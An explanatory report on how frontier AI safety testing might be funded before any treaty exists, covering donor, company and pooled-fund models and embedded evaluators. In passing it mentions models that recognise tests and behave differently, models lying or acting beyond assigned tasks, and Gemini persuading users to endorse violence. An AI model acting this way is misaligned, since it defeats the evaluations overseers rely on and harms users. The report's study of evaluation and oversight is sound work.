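# Interim pooled financing for frontier AI safety before an international agreement

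## What interim pooled financing is and why no treaty yet governs it

In interim pooled financing, several contributors put money into one fund and spend it under one set of rules before the agreement or institution meant to govern the fund permanently exists. For frontier AI safety, the contributors could be philanthropic donors, governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). Their money would pay for research into keeping such models under control and for tests of what the models can do. As of early December 2026, no treaty settles who should run such a fund, who must pay into it or who decides what it buys.

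In a pooled fund, each contributor gives up sole control of its own money and gets a say over everybody's. Much of what companies already do with their money doesn't meet this definition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", with a further 2 per cent at the board's discretion for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value, The National reported. The plan is subject to shareholders' approval, and the fund could become very large. But it would not be pooled, because it would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, with Anthropic as the only contributor and decision-maker.

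A pooled fund is interim when it opens before its permanent legal basis is in place. An established international organisation can charge its members assessed contributions, which they owe under an agreed formula. An interim fund has no one it can charge, so it depends on voluntary contributions, which each contributor may choose to make, change or stop. Most arguments about interim funds eventually involve this dependence.

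### The path of one contribution

Suppose a government wants to give $20 million over four years to a fund for testing AI models (the figures are invented). It first makes a pledge, perhaps through a minister's announcement at a summit. The pledge is a political promise that a court is unlikely to enforce, and the legislature may not yet have approved the money. Next the government signs a contribution agreement, which fixes the amount, the payment dates and any conditions. At this point it may also earmark the money, restricting it to a named purpose such as tests for biological-weapons risk. Heavy earmarking defeats the purpose of pooling because it leaves the fund's board little money to allocate. Even after the government signs, later instalments often depend on each year's budget vote.

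The government then pays its first $5 million to the trustee, the body that legally holds the fund's money and pays it out on the instructions of the fund's board. An interim fund can use an existing development bank or foundation as its trustee, which can open an account, sign contracts and answer for the books while the fund itself has no legal personality. The board, which usually includes contributors and may include others, chooses from proposals that staff or outside experts have screened. It then instructs the trustee either to release a grant for a programme the recipient designed or to pay under a contract for specified work, such as a test of a named model by a set date. The recipient reports its spending and findings, the trustee reports on the accounts, and the government reads both reports before it pays the next instalment.

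A government that announced $20 million may, after a year, have paid in $5 million, of which the board has spent $2 million. All three figures are accurate, so anyone comparing funds needs to know whether a given figure is the amount announced, paid in or spent.

Some contributions are made in kind and never pass through the trustee's account. A developer may give computing time, model credits or staff hours. These are useful but hard to value. Credits with a list price of a million dollars may cost the developer much less to provide, and the recipient can spend them only on that developer's models.

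### What the money buys, and who benefits

Much of the spending would go to independent evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices. They typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure capability in areas such as hacking or biology, some look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and others assess the company's safety procedures. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The fund would therefore have to pay to train new people as well as hire existing ones, particularly if it wants people with no ties to the developers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy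 Adelard, described such people as hard to find.

Computing time is the other large expense, and how an evaluator pays for it affects its independence. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on AI companies' products, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A pooled fund could pay for that computing power instead. Whether developers should contribute to the fund is a separate dispute.

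Research grants matter because the tests are not very good yet, and a fund that bought only evaluations would be buying more tests that their own makers do not fully trust. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test setting. Models that recognise a test and behave differently make this worse.

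Funding alone does not guarantee evaluators enough access to a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. More money would have let SecureBio assign more people to the work, but it would not have extended the time they had. The developer controls access, and today no law obliges it to grant any. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, avoids part of this problem. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September with the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

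When an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw and publishes it, everyone can use the finding, including governments and companies that paid nothing. This is the free-rider problem. Suppose a testing programme costs $10 million and spares each of ten governments $3 million in expected harm, with the benefit shrinking in proportion if the programme shrinks. The total benefit is $30 million, so the programme is worth having. If all ten governments pay $1 million, each comes out $2 million ahead. If one pays nothing, the programme shrinks to $9 million and the benefit to each government falls to $2.7 million. The government that paid nothing comes out $2.7 million ahead, while the others come out $1.7 million ahead. Each dollar spent returns three dollars to the group but only 30 cents to the government that pays it, so if every government considers only its own return, none will fund the programme.

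In practice, free-riding does not stop all spending. Some contributors get private benefits from paying, such as a board seat, trained staff or an early look at confidential results. A government that expects more than $10 million of harm to itself would pay for the whole programme alone. Britain already runs its own AI Security Institute (AISI), and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. More likely, a few willing contributors pay and choose the topics, and total spending is less than the group as a whole would want.

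### What states and companies have agreed so far

States usually solve a free-rider problem with a treaty that commits each of them to pay. They negotiate, sign and ratify the treaty, and once it enters into force, it legally binds the states that ratified it. No such treaty exists for funding AI safety. Governments and companies produced three texts in the autumn of 2026, but all three are political rather than legally binding.

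On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. None of this is legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), and there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

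The Accord creates no common budget and no duty to pay into one. Its premise is instead that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord does imply spending, since six companies have now promised to work with outside evaluators, but each makes its own arrangements. The nearest thing to a governing body is a promise that the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Trump has since announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must deliver a report within 120 days, or around the beginning of February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its job is to coordinate the federal government, which is quite different from managing a fund.

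The United States and China announced theirs a few days earlier, on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They nearly match, announcing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions money or a joint secretariat. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each side would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other, and probably assign technical people to the work. The channel will need some staff, but each government could pay for its own side of it.

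The next steps were modest. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The following day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

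The Paris call of 9 November comes closest to describing work that a common fund could pay for. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed, alongside AI companies and civil society groups. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Bessent and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended, but their countries did not sign, nor did China.

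According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, early warning of serious incidents, and a shared public repository for non-sensitive test results. Developers also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems. All of this costs money, including maintaining the repository, yet the reported commitments include no budget and no duty to pay. Nor did the signatories create a governing body; they agreed only to study a mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions. A public repository also worsens the free-rider problem, because it is meant to let people read the results without paying.

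Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, and Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He named four aims: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act.

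None of his published aims concerns a fund. Citing Politico, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reported on 4 December that few people know what form the compact will take and that it would need American and Chinese assent. The article also expects no substantive move in Miami. Washington resists international regulation. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, its foreign ministry said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Those positions leave little common ground on who would run a permanent institution, and even less on who would pay for it.

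The G20 can raise money without a treaty, though. At its London summit in 2009, countries pledged over $1 trillion to fight the financial crisis, a figure the British government repeated in *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* (2025). Much of that money went through the International Monetary Fund, which had existed since the 1940s and already had members, voting rules and accounts. AI safety has no equivalent institution to receive pooled money.

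People who think this work needs money sooner than a treaty could supply it disagree about who should act first. Some want donors to fund a provisional institution now. Others want the AI companies to pay, because they create the risk and have the revenue, or want one or a few governments to open a fund that the rest can join. A further group thinks nobody should start collecting money until states have agreed on the international institution. These camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether a fund can be kept temporary, either by a sunset clause, which closes it on a set date or event unless its governing body decides otherwise, or by a handover clause, which transfers its money, staff or duties to a later institution. The others are whether early money draws states into an agreement or gives them a reason to postpone one, who may legitimately decide how to spend it, and whether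 investors in AI companies would see a common fund as reassurance or as a warning.

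## The case for donors to pay for a provisional institution

Donors could found an institution themselves and offer it to governments later. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) asked one or more philanthropists for a gift "in the tens of millions of dollars" for this. The money would pay for 50 to 60 experts to work full-time in one place for three years. After that, or sooner if possible, the institution and its assets could pass to the United Nations. David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to manage research at Meta. Anamitra Deb works for Omidyar Network, itself a philanthropic organisation.

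The institution's first job would be to help any government or legislature writing AI rules by providing legal and technical staff, translators and advice on getting bills passed. It would also draft a global standard for licensing AI systems, so that a tested version would be ready when a country made licensing compulsory. Its staff would bring together the bodies that now write technical standards separately, coordinate research in the public interest, and record their own successes and failures for whoever replaced them. Safety testing would be a small part of the work, mostly in the form of guidelines for developers. Harris and Deb write more about discrimination, sexual deepfakes and disinformation than about losing control of frontier models. A donor worried mainly about loss of control would therefore be paying mostly for policy work and only partly for safety work. If one donor gave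 the whole sum, the interim institution would not be a pooled fund.

The main argument for donor funding is speed. UN officials told Harris and Deb in 2024 that a small team was meant to grow into a full UN AI Office by the end of 2025. Harris and Deb called that timetable "woefully inadequate" given how fast companies were releasing new systems. A foundation can approve a grant without waiting for a budget vote. Foundations can also usually tolerate more risk of failure than governments can, so Harris and Deb borrow the term "risk capital" for philanthropic money.

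They add that rival states do not want to be the first to restrain themselves without knowing that others will follow. If donors set up the institution, no state has to move first. A donor can pay to set up a body, but governments would still have to decide to restrict their own companies, which is the commitment they are afraid to make first.

Harris and Deb do not break their estimate down, but if "tens of millions" means $30 million to $90 million over three years, the annual budget would be $10 million to $30 million. With 50 to 60 experts, that is about $167,000 to $200,000 per expert per year at the low end and $500,000 to $600,000 at the high end. This has to cover travel, meetings and upkeep as well as salaries. The plan also includes a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme to give researchers access to computing power. At $167,000 per expert, almost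 nothing would be left for computing, and even the higher budget would not buy much.

### The Turner and Gates precedents

In 1997 the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues from the UN in protest at its inefficiency. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, announced a gift of $1 billion, which he first intended to pay off that debt. He set up the United Nations Foundation to pass the money to UN causes. According to Harris and Deb, the foundation later inspired or channelled hundreds of millions of dollars more from companies, individuals and governments. UN officials kept control of how the money was used through a joint committee with the foundation and a UN partnerships fund, whose advisory board is chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General. Harris and Deb suggest that a similar arrangement could link their institution to the UN or move it into the UN.

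Turner's gift is good evidence that the UN can take private money under its own supervision, which would matter on the day of the transfer. It is poor evidence that a donor can found an intergovernmental body, because Turner gave to an organisation more than fifty years old, with member states, a charter and officials who could set terms. For up to three years, the new institution would have nobody in that position. Harris and Deb do not claim that the gift got Washington to pay what it owed, and they concede that, ideally, the UN would never have needed rescuing.

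Their other example is the Gates Foundation's support for the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2018–2019 the United States gave the WHO $893 million, about 15 per cent of its budget, and the foundation came second with $531 million, about 9 per cent. From 1998 to 2023 the foundation appears to have given well over $5 billion. So a private donor can expand an international body's work for decades, but the WHO, too, had existed for half a century before the money came. Harris and Deb cite the sums as added capacity. A sceptic could see them as a sign of dependence, because an organisation that gets a large part of its budget from one foundation has good reason to care what that foundation likes to fund, whether or not the foundation has a vote.

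A less famous case in the same paper fits better because philanthropic donors sped up work on AI before any treaty existed. They helped pay for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a group of 38 experts, so that it could start without waiting for contributions from member states. But the UN convened the group. None of these cases involved donors setting up a public body first and then looking for governments to take it over.

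### What donors paid for instead

No donor appears to have taken up the proposal, although Harris and Deb also published it as a book chapter. Lack of money does not explain this. Harris and Deb estimated that American private foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. In October 2024, a month after their paper came out, the evaluator METR announced a grant of about the size they had asked for. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a joint funding initiative housed at TED, had raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

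On 14 August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had "raised commitments of around $71 million" in the previous six months, about five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in the whole of 2024. But the $71 million is an announced amount, and if donors paid it over three years, METR would receive nearly $24 million a year, less than double its 2024 contributions.

METR's list of supporters over the years includes The Audacious Project, the Sijbrandij, Packard, LaCentra-Sumerlin and Astralis foundations, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR also has public support from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot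 accept donations from frontier developers' employees, or donations made at their direction, but it does use the companies' models partly for free.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person non-profit. Spending $71 million over three years would give it almost $800,000 per person per year at that size, well above the top of the range for Harris and Deb's experts. METR will presumably hire, which would bring the figure down. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said it was struggling to find enough researchers despite the money it had raised. An institution that wanted 50 to 60 experts in one place would need about twice METR's staff. Many of them would be lawyers and policy specialists, who may be easier to find. For the technical posts,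 a donor's ability to pay quickly would help less than Harris and Deb suppose.

Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, made the same kind of choice. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The grant was for general support, so Epoch can decide how to spend it. That single grant was about three-quarters of what the cheapest version of the interim institution would cost.

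One likely reason for the pattern is that an evaluator or a research group can be useful without official standing. METR, for example, can publish once a developer gives it access. A body set up to help governments write compatible laws is of little use until governments ask for its help, and donor funding cannot make them ask.

Even with gifts on this scale, evaluators have no settled source of long-term funding. In October 2026 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was still asking who would pay for their work, and told CNBC that the field needed "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

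### How a pool chooses its grants

Most of the large sums went straight from a donor to a recipient. Pooled funds for AI safety exist, but those that publish their totals are much smaller. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five frontier AI grants totaling about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026. Members of the Founders Pledge community gave $200,000 of that directly. Contributors to the fund let its staff choose the grants, and the staff began by looking for gaps (Founders Pledge, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026).

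The staff found that regulators had the authority to test frontier models but lacked the means to test for the right risks or compare results. The staff also found that a government could dismantle the institutions that would use the tests, and that these institutions tended to duplicate one another's work.

Three grants addressed the lack of means. FAR.AI, a safety research group, got $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for use by the European AI Office. In earlier testing, FAR.AI had found Google's Gemini persuading users to endorse mass violence, and Google then cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Apart Research got $200,000 for similar work, timed to finish before the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The EvalEval Coalition got $63,000 for a public dashboard for comparing test results.

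The other two grants were closer to politics. Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, got $301,600 to run coordination groups for about 130 organisations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, got $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, on the reasoning that defending them costs less than rebuilding them. So this pool spent about a million dollars doing some of what the interim institution was meant to do with tens of millions. It supplied expertise to existing regulators who lacked it.

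Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, coordinates giving but is not a pooled fund in the strict sense, because each funder keeps control of its own money. Evaluators draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The participants then take turns giving to the applicant they value most at that moment. In an invented example, an evaluator scores the first million dollars to a testing group at 10, the second million at 4, and the first million to a think tank at 6. With $2 million to allocate, she gives one million to each. If another funder has already given the testing group its first million, she starts with the think tank. The curves therefore stop several donors from all filling the same funding gap.

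*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), written by one of the evaluators, reported that the organisers expected to distribute about $20 million in the first round, with recommendations due about two months after applications closed. It also expects substantial new donations from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. METR's rules prevent it from accepting much of that money while those donors work at a frontier developer. Other organisations may accept it, but part of a donor-funded institution's budget would then depend on the success of the companies it was monitoring.

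A discretionary pool can also close quickly. Longview Philanthropy opened its Emerging Challenges Fund to the public in August 2022, and its own grantmakers chose the recipients. In 2025 the fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, by Longview Philanthropy's count, or about $690 each on average. It is now closing after granting more than $3.5 million (Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page). Longview still runs a private Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months (Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*). Donors can open or close a fund without anyone's permission, which is a problem for an institution that governments are supposed to rely on.

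### Who sets the agenda before governments arrive

By the time governments took over a three-year-old prototype, its staff would have decided which harms to study, which legislatures to help first and what a licence should require. Governments could start again, but some might already have copied the drafts into law, and the rest would have to persuade them to abandon it. Harris and Deb want this early influence, since the point of testing a licensing standard in advance is that somebody will adopt it.

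Harris and Deb answer the objection by pointing to the word "interim" in the institution's name. They write that it "signals humility", because such a body needs a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run. They also accept that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical, that the institution must put checks on its funders' power, and that civil society groups should advise donors on where to invest.

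This concedes the principle but leaves governance during the first three years unsettled. Harris and Deb do not propose a board, voting rules or a conflict-of-interest policy for that period, when the prototype would do its most influential work. Civil society groups could advise a donor but not overrule one. Harris and Deb also say only that the transfer "could" happen. A handover clause might bind the donors to it, but the UN would still have to agree.

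Evaluators funded by donations face a similar complaint. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reported that several of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. It also named the Trump adviser David Sacks as a critic of METR. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has also criticised donor-funded evaluators.

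Others can set the agenda before governments reach an agreement. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to meet and set standards among themselves. If donors stay out, the companies may write the first drafts of those standards.

The strength of the objection depends on what donors fund. Donors who pay for manipulation tests choose the topic, but another laboratory with access to the model can rerun the tests, and a regulator can ignore the results. A second laboratory cannot check a licensing standard, because it consists of judgements about who may build what. Donors in a hurry therefore have a stronger case for funding tests than for writing the rules that governments would later inherit.

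## The case for AI companies to pay into a common fund

Donors can pay for tests quickly, but they can also stop paying. Frontier developers have far more money, so they are the obvious source of funding. But an evaluator who takes a company's money has a reason to please it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that working unpaid does not fully solve this, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report must still ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" With a common fund, developers would still provide the money, but someone else would choose and pay the evaluator.

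### The 0.05 per cent plan

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worked out one such fund in some detail in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Santeri Koivula is a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie at SaferAI, both non-profits concerned with AI risk. They base their plan on TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie also cite Enron as a warning, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

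Under the plan, each developer would pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI development. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would approve evaluators based on their own security and their record in red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to expose its flaws). It would then choose and pay an evaluator for each developer and replace that evaluator after a set period, much as Britain requires listed companies to change auditors.

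A developer would therefore owe the same amount whatever the evaluator found, which removes one conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie list others that a pool leaves in place. An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer where they used to work, or may hope for a job there later. The fund would need separate rules for those conflicts.

They put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each. A contribution of 0.05% would be $9.5 million to $50 million per company, which they round to $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, the index of large American companies.

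Capital spending has since risen a great deal. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). At 0.05 per cent, the four would owe about $363 million in total, or $91 million each on average. The total is about five times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August.

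The real bill would be smaller, because the $725 billion includes spending on things other than AI development, such as Amazon's warehouses and data centres that run ordinary cloud services, advertising and video. Even data centres full of AI chips are used much of the time to answer customers' questions with finished models, which is arguably not development. If half of the $725 billion counted, the fund would collect $181 million; if a fifth counted, it would collect $73 million. Companies don't normally publish the share, so each would have to estimate its own contribution, and the fund would need someone to check those estimates before it could start auditing models.

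A worse problem is that a developer can avoid almost the entire charge by renting its computing, because rent is an operating cost and the plan counts only capital spending. A hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on its own equipment and $20 billion a year on rented computing would owe $500,000 under the plan as written. If rent counted, it would owe $10.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing on a large scale, so the formula would charge them lightly and the companies they rent from heavily, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the ones most in need of examination.

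Charging companies for the computing they use in development, whether owned or rented, would fix most of this. To avoid charging twice for the same chips, the fund would have to bill the developer that trains in a rented data centre and exempt the data centre's owner. It would also need to see the rental contracts, which contain information that rivals would want.

Koivula and Tlaie want contributions to grow automatically with the pace of development. But if companies slowed down, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged in September, the fund would shrink while existing models still needed testing. A minimum contribution would prevent that.

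### The pool that companies already have

Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they had founded that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) reported initial funding of more than $10 million. The other donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and the McGovern and Packard foundations, although the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its share. The announcement did not say how much of the total came from the companies.

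The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, administered the fund at first. Outside experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers were to advise it. About six months later, the fund awarded its first grants to researchers it had approached, for new ways of evaluating models' capabilities and risks. Only research on deployed models was eligible, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule would exclude much of what evaluators now want to see. For example, Apollo Research is examining unreleased models and training checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) at OpenAI.

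In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The fund has distributed two rounds of grants, and the Forum announced new grantees in December 2025. The Forum will spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

The fund lost its independent administrator within two years, without any company breaking a promise. The administrator closed, and the contributors' own association took over the money because it was the most readily available replacement. An interim fund could easily guard against this by naming a successor administrator in its founding documents.

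The fund is also discouragingly small. In 2023 the companies expected further contributions from other partners, yet the Forum still describes it as a "$10 million+ initiative". Under the 0.05 per cent plan, a single company at the bottom of the range would owe about $10 million every year.

The AI Safety Fund shows that four rivals can pool money and let outsiders award grants from it. It is much weaker evidence for the plan's central feature, which is sending evaluators to examine contributors' newest models. The AI Safety Fund pays for research, and a researcher who invents a better test threatens a contributor less than an evaluator who examines its newest model.

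### Who paid whom in the autumn of 2026

When developers started letting evaluators work inside their offices, they did not use the fund. Each made its own arrangements.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected from any one company. But the figure is an expected investment in capacity, which could include training and software, so it is not an estimate of what evaluating Claude costs.

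Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Accenture also pays Anthropic, as the largest user of its programming product, Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). On the day Accenture's selection was announced, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter that would rule out an evaluator with this kind of other business with the company it evaluates, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

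Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and added, in a passage CNBC quoted, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources." The company had already taken that position in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Anthropic's statement supports the case for a common fund, since the company paying the evaluator agrees that somebody else should pay. But the statement commits Anthropic to little. The company named no amount, date or formula, and did not promise to move its Accenture money into a pool if its rivals opened one. It has also belonged since 2023 to a pool that could have grown.

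The arrangement with METR works differently. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic provides the access, but METR pays its employees from donations. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks and practices, though it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

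Some evidence suggests that an evaluator on these financial terms will publish awkward findings. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, in a separate project using Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was embarrassing because Anthropic's chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. The article also reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. A pooled fund would not have changed that, because the redactions came with access to the data and did not depend on who paid.

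OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the clearest payment terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment for its six-week pilot. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. It also approves each Transluce employee who takes part, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. METR has a rule against taking company money, so it took none from OpenAI for its review of the July attack on Hugging Face.

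It is less clear who pays for the people from Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI has promised Apollo's team of six the tools and computing it needs for testing. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Such contract work may well make models safer, but it is a different service from telling the public whether they are safe.

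METR and Transluce have therefore already ended the reliance on developers' cash that Koivula and Tlaie worry about, by finding donors rather than through a fund. They still depend on developers in two ways. First, developers give them free computing and could withdraw it. AVERI, a non-profit auditor of frontier developers, has the same arrangement. It refuses cash from these companies and their executives but accepts credits from six of them, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Second, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them, and can decline to choose the same evaluator again.

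Refusing the industry's money also depends on donors being willing to pay for its inspections indefinitely. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, raised pooled industry funding as one option when asked how to finance auditing at scale.

A pool might also help evaluators get access, though only indirectly. OpenAI set different terms for each of its four assessors, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized (its publisher is suing OpenAI). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;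 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). A small non-profit that wants access has little power to negotiate such terms. A fund that hired most of the available evaluators could insist on one standard contract for all of them, if its board wanted to.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as Anthropic does with Accenture. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

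The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

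Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the earlier misreporting was evidently not due to a lack of skill.

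Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

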